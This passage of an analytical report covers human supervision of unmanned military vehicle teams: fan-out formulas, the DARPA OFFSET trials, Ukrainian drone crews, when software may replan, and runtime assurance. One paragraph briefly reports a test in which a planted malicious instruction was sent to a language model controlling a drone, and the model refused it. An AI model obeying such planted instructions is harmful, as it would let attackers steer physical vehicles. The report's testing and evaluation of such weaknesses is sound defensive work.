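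### How to test whether a machine has understood

Soldiers often show that they have understood an order by giving a back-brief, in which they explain in their own words the task and how they will do it. Aldridge and colleagues required one from their participants before the mission began. A back-brief helps catch a misheard order, but it is weak evidence that a language model has understood one, because the model can write an excellent summary and then produce a plan that does not fit it.

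A better test would examine the software's plans. Several officers could read the commander's intent and, before seeing any output, write down what they would want the team to do in situations the order does not cover. Some cases should come in pairs that differ only in purpose. For example, an aircraft ordered to watch a building should stay out of sight if the aim is to catch a courier, but fly in plain view if the aim is to deter looters. Software that produces the same plan for both has not used the purpose. Other pairs should state the same purpose in different words, and the plan should stay the same.

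The test also needs cases in which the system should ask, such as orders with missing information and situations where the officers themselves disagree. Otherwise a system that always guesses could score well by guessing what most officers would do.

A test would need many cases to justify much confidence. Software that misunderstands 1% of orders has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score on 300 independent cases would therefore be reasonable evidence of an error rate below 1%, but only for situations like those in the test. People who had no part in writing the order should contribute some of the cases, since they are more likely to think of a purpose that its writers forgot to state.

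## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Software that can interpret its orders still needs a human supervisor, and one person can effectively supervise only a limited number of vehicles at once. Researchers call this number fan-out. It affects how much of the commander's work software must do.

### The fan-out formula

The usual formula needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on software for robot swarms, adds the two times and divides by the interaction time, which comes to the same as:

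fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a vehicle can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, because the operator has just enough time to attend to four other vehicles while the first works alone.

This leaves no spare time, and it works only if the vehicles need help neatly one after another. In practice some of them have to wait, because the operator is busy, has not noticed the problem or is still deciding which vehicle to help. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, define waiting time as the time a vehicle spends performing poorly, and note that researchers have used it to improve fan-out predictions. The longer formula adds it to the interaction time:

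fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the answer falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

A wait of 15 seconds is realistic for this example. Suppose the operator helps vehicles in the order they ask, and both times vary randomly around their averages of 60 and 15 seconds. A standard queueing model then gives these results:

| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Fan-out with that wait |
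|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds | 2.8 |

Once the formula includes the waiting that the team itself causes, it supports at most three vehicles. With five, the operator would be idle a fifth of the time, but the vehicles would still wait too long.

A low average workload can be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from measurements of a single robot, that ten robots practising tasks with objects such as test tubes would occupy one operator for only 9% to 31% of the time. It warns that these averages do not rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits.

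Engineers still use fan-out to choose team sizes. In *FleetScape* (2026), a control system for fleets of inspection drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Relaunching a charged drone took 5 seconds, switching to manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS took 38, and replanning routes took 51. About half the interactions were relaunches, so these figures imply that one person could supervise roughly nine to twelve drones. If every interaction were a replanning, one person could supervise only five.

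### Teams that coordinate among themselves

The formula assumes that the vehicles are independent and that the operator deals with them one at a time. An autonomic controller breaks both assumptions. It can close a gap in a patrol by moving several vehicles without involving the operator, and the operator can direct a whole group with one play.

A 30-second command that directs ten vehicles takes three seconds per vehicle. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, the basic formula would give 60 ÷ 3 + 1 = 21 vehicles. But if one vehicle gets stuck, the operator may need the full 30 seconds for that vehicle alone. The average interaction time therefore depends on how often the group command works, and the formula doesn't account for that.

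Coordination can also create work for the supervisor. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared supervising delivery drones that flew independently with supervising drones that had to work together to set and watch a controlled fire along a ridge. The fire job gave the supervisor nearly twice as many different tasks, partly because it required coordinating with other people and with drones doing different work.

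Fan-out varies a lot even among search tasks. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work in which the benefit of adding simulated robots to a search levelled off at about eight robots. In its own experiments, some tasks showed no plateau.

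Someone also has to decide what counts as acceptable performance, because neglect time depends on it. An aircraft photographing an empty building can circle for five minutes with a jammed camera and do little harm. If it is following a car through a town, it may lose the car within ten seconds. The same aircraft and operator could have a fan-out of ten in the first case and one in the second. A claim that one person can supervise 20 vehicles therefore means little without the task, the rate of surprises and the consequences of missing one.

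### Results from simulation

Many simulations have found limits well below 20. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, reviews studies in which using two vehicles improved target tracking but three or more became hard to manage. In another study, operators with four vehicles had an unacceptable workload for most of the mission, and their performance suffered particularly when they had to communicate. Several studies found that people detected fewer targets and understood the situation less well as they monitored more systems.

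These results may be consistent with the IMPACT trials, where operators supervised a dozen vehicles with the help of plays and software that chose which vehicles to use. Some of the earlier studies automated only basic work such as navigation. Rebensky and colleagues think researchers have spent too much effort looking for an upper limit and too little on how people and vehicles should divide the work.

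There is little evidence on larger teams. ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers and found no field studies of missions like those it had in mind. The simulated groups ranged from 2 to 20 vehicles, with too little usable data on workload beyond about 10 to 15 vehicles. ASSURE therefore built a computer model of a person supervising up to 100 delivery drones.

In this model, the number of drones often had one of the largest effects on workload, but most effects were small. This result partly reflects the researchers' assumption that each extra drone adds less workload than the one before. The modelling software normally adds the same workload for every drone, but they changed this because scanning twice as many objects on a display does not necessarily take twice as long. They had no data from real supervisors of 100 drones to check the assumption against.

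The effect of a surprise on workload depended heavily on procedure. A lost control link or a collision added little work if the supervisor could pass the affected drone to a colleague, and more if they had to deal with it themselves. An emergency in the airspace reduced the workload because it grounded drones. In the model, the supervisor finished dealing with the surprise before going back to normal monitoring, so it can't be used to measure what a distracted person would miss among the other 99 drones.

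### A hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested much larger teams in its OFFSET programme. The programme's eventual goal was for one pilot to steer 250 drones through a mock city, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from the programme's final exercise, held in an army training town at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

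Two trained people took turns as swarm commander, with around 100 real and virtual vehicles on the busiest days. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a 3D view of the town, and could release a prepared mission plan phase by phase or call a tactic, such as surveying a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combined cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical work, using sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level. This is 3.1%, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates.)

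The commander was overloaded mostly during difficult periods. In the first 35 minutes of a demonstration for visitors, the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates showed overload. The highest score, 70.23, came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still blocked and whether returning vehicles had finished their task or been put out of action.

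The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to command the 30 virtual vehicles the team had switched to. It had little to do with the size of the swarm. On another occasion, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. The same commander felt "red lined" when the software's choice of vehicles became unreliable and they had to select each one by hand. When software that had made a large swarm manageable failed, the commander could therefore have to take back much of the work.

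Both subjects had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so the result may not apply to an ordinary operator. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues had to estimate visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical work. Other team members watched for safety, changed batteries and restarted equipment, so the one person commanding the swarm did not run it alone.

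The study measured workload, stress and fatigue. It didn't compare the swarm with a smaller one or test how many important events a commander missed. The vehicles' recognition task was unusually easy because printed tags stood for civilians, enemies and explosives. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that live video or less reliable recognition could increase the workload.

### Crews and drones in Ukraine

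Ukrainian forces have a strong reason to have each person control more drones, because Russia has far more soldiers. The best-known system comes from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. A September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, available in To Vima as *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, quotes an unnamed Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than a hundred times. The officer usually flew three drones and said that others had used up to eight. The system needed a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and a drone operator), compared with nine people without the software.

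This is a large saving, but a crew of three for three drones still means one person per drone. Even with eight drones, there are fewer than three per crew member.

In a typical attack, one drone scouts a trench and two others carry bombs. The operator chooses the area to search and orders the drones to attack once they find an enemy position. The drones then decide which one releases its bombs and when. Swarmer says a person ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. A person does give the order to attack, but in this account the operator may give it before the drones have found the target.

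The company's own figures are much larger. Its founder told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had used the software in more than 70,000 operations, and told the Wall Street Journal about tests with up to 25 drones. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that the software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. These mission counts do not show how many drones flew together or what the operator checked. Fink and Westlake also describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage, which is closer supervision than the officer described. Ukraine's Arms Monitor quotes the company's goal as "to replace all UAV operators."

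Outside observers are more cautious. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis in the Ukrainian military publication Militarnyi, accepts that Swarmer's drones share out work and adapt to losses, but considers groups of three, eight or 25 small. It concludes that neither side yet uses coordinated swarms on a large scale. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, one operator per drone is normal for most cheap, replaceable drones in Ukraine, and several operators per system is typical elsewhere.

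Other Ukrainian systems save labour during the long flight to and from a target. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, a unit called Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. A target may be more than 25 minutes away, and the pilot connects to each drone for only a few minutes to line up the strike. If that took five minutes and the flight there and back took 50, the basic formula would allow 50 ÷ 5 + 1 = 11 drones. But if even five arrived together, the last would have to wait 20 minutes near the target. Staggering the arrivals would avoid the wait but give the enemy more warning.

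Cargo flights work in a similar way. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control only for the last few minutes. The ministry, which is promoting the technology, credits it with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, though other changes during that month could have contributed to the increase. The ministry does not say how many drones each operator supervises.

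Reconnaissance may be the easiest task in which to increase the number of vehicles per operator. Sine Engineering, which sells navigation modules, describes a drone that flies to an observation point, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. The company's claim that one operator can run several such drones is plausible, but a person still has to examine the images.

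### Searching, patrolling and using force

There is reasonable evidence that a trained person can supervise about a dozen vehicles in searches and patrols if software handles the routes and helps choose which vehicles to use. The Fort Campbell results show that experts with a large support team can supervise around 100, but they do not establish that as a normal workload.

Patrols suit large teams because a vehicle that needs help can usually wait with little harm. An aircraft can often circle safely while the controller sends another to cover its area. The commander should still keep the team small enough for one person to manage when a link has failed and several vehicles need help, rather than sizing it for average conditions. If a second operator can take over the problem vehicles, the first can supervise more, but the commander should count both people when calculating the number of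 vehicles per person.

An operator can send ten aircraft to search a valley with one command, but has to decide on the use of force separately for each target, because knowing that one truck is a lawful target reveals almost nothing about the next. If ten vehicles each report a possible target within ten minutes, and each report takes three minutes to check, the operator has half an hour of work. Better coordination among the vehicles would not shorten that work, and might even produce the reports faster.

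The relevant limit is therefore the number of attacks a person can judge properly in a given time, and neither the swarm exercise nor the Ukrainian accounts measured it. A normal workload score does not show that the operator identified the target correctly or would have noticed a software mistake. Until someone tests those judgements with realistic targets and interruptions, commanders have no good basis for assuming that a person who can supervise 100 vehicles on patrol can also supervise 100 that are looking for targets.

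## When may software change the plan?

An operator with a dozen vehicles cannot approve every change of speed or course, but some changes decide whether the mission succeeds. Three of Willard's tasks involve altering a plan already under way: advancing the plan, countering the enemy and adjusting apportionment. At the base, one event can require all three. If a patrol boat is late to meet an intruder, the intruder may turn towards another gate, and an aircraft may have to leave its own task to follow it.

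### Noticing that a vehicle is late

Coronado and Lange (2018) describe a plan monitor that works as follows:

1. The software models the plan as a network of connected steps.
2. At the start, it stores the time each step should take.
3. Every second, it checks the vehicle's speed, fuel and arrival time against what the plan expects.
4. It shows the result to the operator as a green, yellow or red mark.

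Suppose an aircraft must fly a 6 km leg at 20 metres per second. The stored time for the leg is 6,000 ÷ 20 = 300 seconds. If the aircraft manages only 15 metres per second, the leg takes 6,000 ÷ 15 = 400 seconds. Software that checked only arrivals would not detect the delay until 300 seconds had passed, but software that checks speed can predict it almost immediately.

The early warning is valuable because the chance to catch up does not last. If the aircraft's top speed is 25 metres per second and it flies at 15 for the first *t* seconds, it can still arrive on time only if

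15*t* + 25 × (300 − *t*) ≥ 6,000, which gives *t* ≤ 150 seconds.

A designer could have the mark change from yellow to red at this limit, when the aircraft can no longer make up the time.

A network also helps show whether the delay matters. If the next step starts two minutes after the planned arrival, a delay of 100 seconds does no harm. But if a ground vehicle is waiting for the aircraft to scout the road ahead, every later step moves back too. The stored times need updating whenever the operator diverts the aircraft; otherwise the software would mark the diversion as a delay.

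The monitor's responses range from a fuel warning, which takes little of the operator's attention, to calling in a relay vehicle on its own, which the working agreement would have to allow.

None of these checks shows why the aircraft is slow. It may be flying into a headwind, in which case more power will help but use more fuel, or it may have a damaged engine, which more power could destroy. The design alone also doesn't show how well operators would use the coloured marks, and the IMPACT trials did not separately test that station's own late-arrival monitor.

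### When the enemy does something new

A late aircraft misses a time set in the plan. A change in the enemy's behaviour is harder to deal with, because the plan's assumptions may be wrong even if every vehicle is on time.

The 2012 chapter by Lange and colleagues includes an experiment on this problem in which seven simulated vehicles patrolled an area while threats appeared at random along its four edges. One team followed a search pattern scripted by people. The other used tactics from Multiagent HyperNEAT, a learning method that computes each vehicle's behaviour from its position in the team. The software can therefore add a vehicle by computing the behaviour for the new position, without redesigning the rest.

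The researchers trained the learned tactics only on this familiar case. They then tried both teams in two new situations, with 100 runs per condition, and counted the average number of threats each team missed:

| Situation | Scripted tactics | Learned tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Seven vehicles, threats from all four sides | 2.37 | 2.47 |
| Seven vehicles, threats from two sides | 7.98 | 3.94 |
| Eleven vehicles, threats from all four sides | 2.32 | 0 |

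The scripted team and the team using learned tactics were statistically equal in the familiar case. When the threats concentrated on two sides, the scripted team missed more than three times as many threats as before. The team using learned tactics missed about 60% more than before, half as many as the scripted team.

This is good evidence that learned tactics can handle an unexpected change better than one particular script, but weaker evidence that software can counter an enemy in Willard's sense. The software used tactics it had learned in the familiar case, rather than recognising that an assumption had failed and drawing up a new plan. The experiment also did not compare it with a commander, who might have moved the whole patrol to the two threatened sides after hearing of the change. The researchers chose that change themselves, while a real enemy would look for the side that the patrol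 covers worst.

Four extra vehicles made no significant difference to the scripted team but enabled the learned tactics to catch every threat (last row of the table). A controller that responds to missed threats by activating more vehicles, as Rainbow did in the coverage simulation, could therefore use up the reserve and gain nothing. Before apportioning more vehicles, it needs some estimate of whether the current tactics can use them.

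Shield AI (2026), an American company, describes a flight test in December 2025 in which its Hivemind software flew two unmanned Navy jets. Simulated enemy aircraft tried to break into the jets' patrol areas or attack friendly forces, and the jets manoeuvred to stop them. The company does not report how often the jets succeeded. Their objective, to defend their patrol positions, stayed fixed throughout the test.

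Letting software choose a new objective is a bigger step, and the US Naval Research Laboratory had already tried it in simulation. *U.S. Naval Research Laboratory Develops UAV Tactical Battle Manager* (Ball, 2017) describes software for unmanned aircraft that accompany a human pilot in air combat. If something unforeseen happens while the pilot is out of reach, each aircraft can select a new goal that nobody programmed in advance. In early simulator studies, expert pilots were positive about trusting the software. This does not establish that it chose the goals they would have wanted, which a commander would need to know before letting it change the purpose of a flight.

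### What human guidance adds

The MIT experiment in which people improved a planner's results by up to 50% also shows where their help matters. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues simulated two unarmed aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft that had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

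The vehicles divided up the work by auction. Each vehicle calculated how much a task would add to the value of its own plan and bid that amount. The vehicles exchanged bids, and the highest bidder took the task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction took less than a second. Two vehicles could also swap tasks without contacting the control station, so a broken link to the station did not stop the work.

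Because the number of possible routes grows so quickly with their length, each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle could search nearby ground efficiently but neglect a distant corner where targets were more likely to be hiding. The operator could correct this by adding a search task in that corner, and the vehicles would bid for it like any other task. The operator also had to approve every weapon release and each new plan from the control station.

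Thirty-one people took part in three ten-minute missions. The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. For comparison, another operator accepted every plan immediately and never added a search task, so the planner ran with almost no human input.

People who worked with the planner changed about 30% of its proposals. They found 20% to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, depending on the replanning interval. They also searched up to 30% more of the area, although this advantage disappeared when new plans came only every 120 seconds. Human guidance made no measurable difference to tracking, which the software already managed 79% to 99% of the time. It also made no difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed, because once somebody had labelled a target, getting the armed aircraft into position required only fixed rules and precise calculation.

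The 50% figure is a best case because Cummings and colleagues based it on the nine participants who consistently reviewed new plans when the software offered them. The other 22 ignored the offers at least some of the time and performed significantly worse. None of the nine had military experience, and they played more video games than average. Guidance can therefore help a lot when people use the planner as its designers intended, but most participants did not.

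The planner searched better when it replanned less often. The researchers think this was because tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approved plan, which left the vehicles more spare time to search. Replanning too often can also waste the operator's attention. A planner may count a 1% higher score as an improvement, but 1% of a 300-second flight is only three seconds. The MIT station was designed to alert the operator only if a new plan was predicted to be at least 10% better. A controller that acts by itself needs a similar threshold, or it may keep moving vehicles for gains smaller than the error in its estimates.

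### Fast plans and missing weather

The US Air Force has compared people with newer software on more complicated planning in a series of experiments called DASH. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that in the second experiment the software generated 1.25 courses of action per second and people generated one every 5.3 minutes, making the software about 400 times as fast. But an official involved said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. The US Department of Defense reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

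The third experiment produced a much more favourable result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard. This casts serious doubt on the assumption that a person will produce a better plan if the software waits.

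The simulation did not fully include weather, though, and the people running the experiment introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure is therefore strong evidence about fuel, timing, routes and combinations of forces, but much weaker evidence about conditions missing from the software's model. It would be sensible for the software to generate the options and the operator to check them against facts the software lacks. The MIT participants did something similar when they sent vehicles to search places the planner had neglected.

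### Reassigning tasks in the air

Recent flight tests have mostly followed this division. In a demonstration announced in December, Lockheed Martin (2025) simulated several kinds of fuel problem on a Stalker, a small unmanned aircraft. Within seconds, software at the ground station analysed the problem and offered the operator new plans. After the operator picked one, the software transferred the Stalker's tasks to a second drone and sent the Stalker home.

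The test covers every step of an apportionment decision, from noticing the shortage to moving the work. The operator made one choice and did not have to reprogram either aircraft. But the company gives no error rate and does not compare the result with that of an operator working unaided. A fuel problem is also one of the easier surprises to handle, because the aircraft can measure its fuel and everyone agrees that it must land before the tank is empty.

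Other tests have given the software more freedom over the route. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* describes flights in Spain with the Hornet, a drone that can serve as an interceptor or strike weapon. A second kind of drone, the V-BAT, watched the area and relayed messages. When it sent a new target location, the Hornet's software planned a low route over the terrain and accounted for threats that appeared on the way, without anyone having to edit the waypoints. The operator still decided whether to attack. In the final round of tests, according to Shield AI (2026), the drone began its last manoeuvre only on the operator's command.

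These are company accounts of planned demonstrations, so they are evidence that the software can do the job under favourable conditions, but they don't establish how often it fails. They do show a workable division of decisions, in which the software could change how the drone reached the target, but a person chose the target and decided whether to attack it.

These replans also all depend on correct information about the aircraft. In April 2026 General Atomics lost an unmanned jet shortly after take-off. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was in the innermost control loop, but the same kind of error could spoil a plan. If a monitor used the wrong weight to forecast fuel consumption, checking the forecast every second would only repeat the mistake. The monitor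 needs an independent measurement, such as the fuel used on the last leg.

### Two accidents with unmanned boats

The US Navy had two serious accidents while testing unmanned boats off California in the summer of 2025. In one, unmanned boats collided, and in the other, an unmanned boat capsized the crewed support boat towing it.

Jeans, reporting for Reuters in August 2025, describes a July test in which one unmanned boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another unmanned boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) uses the video to identify the drifting boat as Saronic's and the one that hit it as BlackSea's.

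A speed check like the one in the plan monitor could have flagged the stalled boat within a second or so, but that would have helped only if the warning reached the other boat's software in time. A boat travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, which leaves an operator very little time to understand the problem and send an order. Onboard software should therefore change the plan without approval when it needs to avoid a collision. Stopping is not always safe, because a stationary boat can be an obstacle to the rest of the team.

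The towing accident happened some weeks earlier, on 23 June. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), someone on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released a safety lock, and the boat switched to autonomous mode while still under tow. In this mode it had to keep 80 metres away from every other object. It sped off with the towboat still attached, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat. The captain fell into the water but escaped serious injury.

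The boat's software was following a rule to stay 80 metres from other objects, which is sensible at sea but impossible on a tow rope. Each attempt to move away pulled the towboat along. The software apparently could not detect that the rule no longer made sense, and the captain, who could see what was happening, had no way to take control. The accident lasted about three minutes. Afterwards the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

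Jeans cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Pentagon's innovation unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The accidents happened at the connections between people, boats and programs from different suppliers, not because of tactical planning, and a mixed team would have many such connections. A controller that is allowed to reassign vehicles should therefore have to confirm that each vehicle has received its new task and is in the right mode to carry it out.

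### Which changes are safe to automate

Whether the software should act alone depends partly on how long a mistake would last compared with how long an approval would take. Suppose an operator takes *w* minutes on average to approve a change, and it takes *u* minutes to notice and undo a wrong one. If a fraction *p* of the software's changes are wrong, each automatic change costs *pu* minutes of harm on average, while each approval costs *w* minutes of delay. Acting alone is better when

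*p* < *w* ÷ *u*.

For example, if an aircraft leaves a gap in the patrol, approval takes two minutes and undoing a bad move takes ten, the software should act alone as long as fewer than 2 ÷ 10 = 20% of its moves are wrong. An error rate of 30% would fail this test, while 3% would pass easily. The calculation assumes that the operator would catch every mistake and that a minute of delay does as much harm as a minute of error. Each assumption biases the result toward either approval or autonomy, but the formula still shows why reversibility matters. If nobody can undo a change, the time needed to undo it, *u*, has no limit, and no ordinary error rate is low enough.

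Applied to the three tasks, this suggests the following defaults:

| Change | Can someone undo it? | Time to decide | What the software may not know | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision | Usually | Seconds | That the vehicle is under tow | Act alone, after a person has enabled autonomous mode |
| Speed up to arrive on time | Yes, apart from the fuel | Minutes | Why the vehicle is slow | Act alone within fuel and engine limits, and report it |
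| Send a spare vehicle to cover a gap | Yes, within minutes | Minutes | What the spare was for | Act alone if a set reserve remains |
| Take a vehicle off another task | Not if it loses a target | Usually minutes | Which task matters more now | Ask for approval |
| Move the patrol in response to the enemy | Only partly | Minutes to hours | Whether the enemy is bluffing | Offer options and ask |
| Choose a new objective | Often not | Varies | What the operation is for | Leave it to the commander |

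The third and fourth rows have different defaults, although both concern apportionment. A commander should therefore grant permission for particular changes rather than for any of Willard's six tasks as a whole. Advancing the plan is mostly suitable for automation, because software can measure delays and usually correct them in small steps. Countering the enemy is the least suitable, because an enemy may create a diversion to make the patrol move. Software can still detect the new pattern and prepare several responses, and a person will often have a minute to choose among them.

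When the software loses contact with the operator, it can continue to make the changes it was already allowed to make, but it should not make any others. An unarmed aircraft that can neither finish its task nor reach the operator should return or wait somewhere safe, unless the commander has given it a specific alternative.

Small changes can also add up. Five reassignments may each be easy to undo, yet together they may use the whole reserve and leave the team doing something the commander never agreed to. The controller should compare the current plan with both the previous step and the last plan a person approved. If the current plan differs from the approved one by more than a set amount, such as three vehicles on new tasks or a quarter of the reserve gone, the controller should prompt the operator to review the whole plan.

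## Which procedures can software check?

A controller that changes the plan also has to keep the team within its procedures, which is another of Willard's six tasks. Some procedures set measurable limits, such as a permitted area, a maximum altitude, a minimum amount of fuel on return, or a requirement to stay within radio range. Others depend on classification, such as a ban on firing at friendly forces or an order that permits attacks only on certain types of vehicle. The hardest require weighing competing considerations, such as expected civilian harm and military advantage under the rule of proportionality.

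One order can combine conditions that software can check with conditions that need human judgement. Suppose a commander tells an armed team to destroy rocket launchers north of a river if the risk to civilians is acceptable. Software can use a map to check whether a target is north of the river. To check whether the target is a rocket launcher, it has to be able to recognise one. It cannot check whether the risk to civilians is acceptable until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable for that launcher on that day.

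### Keeping a vehicle inside a line

IMPACT, the base-defence control station, checks every vehicle's position against the restricted areas once a second. Its policy checker, COMPACT, also predicts violations and can trigger a new route before they happen.

The prediction matters because a vehicle can be obeying a limit and already be certain to break it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

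The same applies to a small aircraft flying straight at the edge of its permitted area. At 20 metres per second and in a 30-degree bank, its turning radius is

*V*² ÷ (*g* × tan 30°) = 400 ÷ (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 71 metres.

The aircraft has to start turning at least 71 metres before the boundary. If the software checks once a second, the aircraft may cover another 20 metres between checks, so the turn should begin at about 91 metres. A program that only compared the current position with the boundary would raise the alarm too late to prevent a crossing.

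Refusing a bad destination is easier before the vehicle sets off towards it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a flight test in which a script ordered a real drone to a point 30 metres outside its permitted area. The server that passed commands to the drone rejected the order, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. In another test, the language model in charge of a real aircraft refused a planted malicious instruction, and the aircraft never armed its motors. The server's refusal deserves more trust, because the server compared coordinates and would presumably reject the same point every time. A single refusal by a language model is weak evidence that it would refuse the next cleverly worded instruction.

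### Rules written into tactics

Lange and colleagues planned to put procedures into Rainbow's tactics. In their coverage simulation, the tactic that adds a vehicle runs only if detection is below the minimum and at least one vehicle is idle. A programmer could write a procedure into this tactic as another condition, for example that the new vehicle's route must avoid every restricted area.

That condition would protect only this tactic, though. The tactic for moving vehicles would need it too, as would any tactic written later. The condition also applies only when the tactic starts, so it would not catch a restricted area that the commander adds while the vehicle is on its way. Conditions in tactics suit rules about when a particular move makes sense. A limit that the team must never break should have its own check on every command, whichever part of the software issues it.

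### A simple controller in reserve

In one version of this check, called runtime assurance, a complex controller or a human pilot operates the vehicle while a monitor tracks how close the vehicle is to a limit. If necessary, a simpler, verified backup controller takes over or modifies the command.

The US Air Force had such a system on its F-16s by 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The software predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft at a height of less than 3,000 feet.

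For an unmanned team, the main advantage is that the monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup once, then update the learned tactics without repeating that work. The backup can be very simple. A ground vehicle can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle somewhere safe. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the complex controller.

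A later project supports the warning. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, trained software to steer simulated satellites with runtime assurance switched on. Unless the training penalised the backup's interventions, the software came to depend on them in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely by itself. A team trained this way might look very reliable until the backup failed.

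In the same project, researchers enforced 14 limits at once, including limits on motion, power and temperature, and designed an interface for the operator to set them. This arrangement also makes sense for a commander, who could choose the area and the fuel reserve without understanding the steering software. However, the researchers left testing the interface with operators for later.

Taking all control away from the pilot at once can be disruptive. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead blend the two commands:

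command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = *e*^(−β*h*)

Here *h* measures how much room the aircraft would have left if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the software intervenes. With β = 1, the backup has about 14% of the control when *h* is 2 and all of it when *h* is 0. If there are several limits, *h* depends on the limit the aircraft is closest to breaking.

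In September 2024 the researchers tested this on a modified F-16 whose pilot tried to break the limits. With a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the pilot steered towards the ceiling and then towards the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. This is strong evidence that software can enforce measurable limits against a determined operator, at least for one aircraft in planned tests.

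A vehicle can fly safely and still be unable to finish its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime assurance deals with collisions and similar dangers to the vehicle. Its check tests whether a high-level command would still let a self-driving car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A patrol aircraft needs a similar check, because a detour around a restricted area could be safe to fly but use the fuel the aircraft needs to get home.

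### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modeled, will obey a stated rule. One method is model checking, in which a computer examines every state the model can reach, while ordinary testing samples only some of them.

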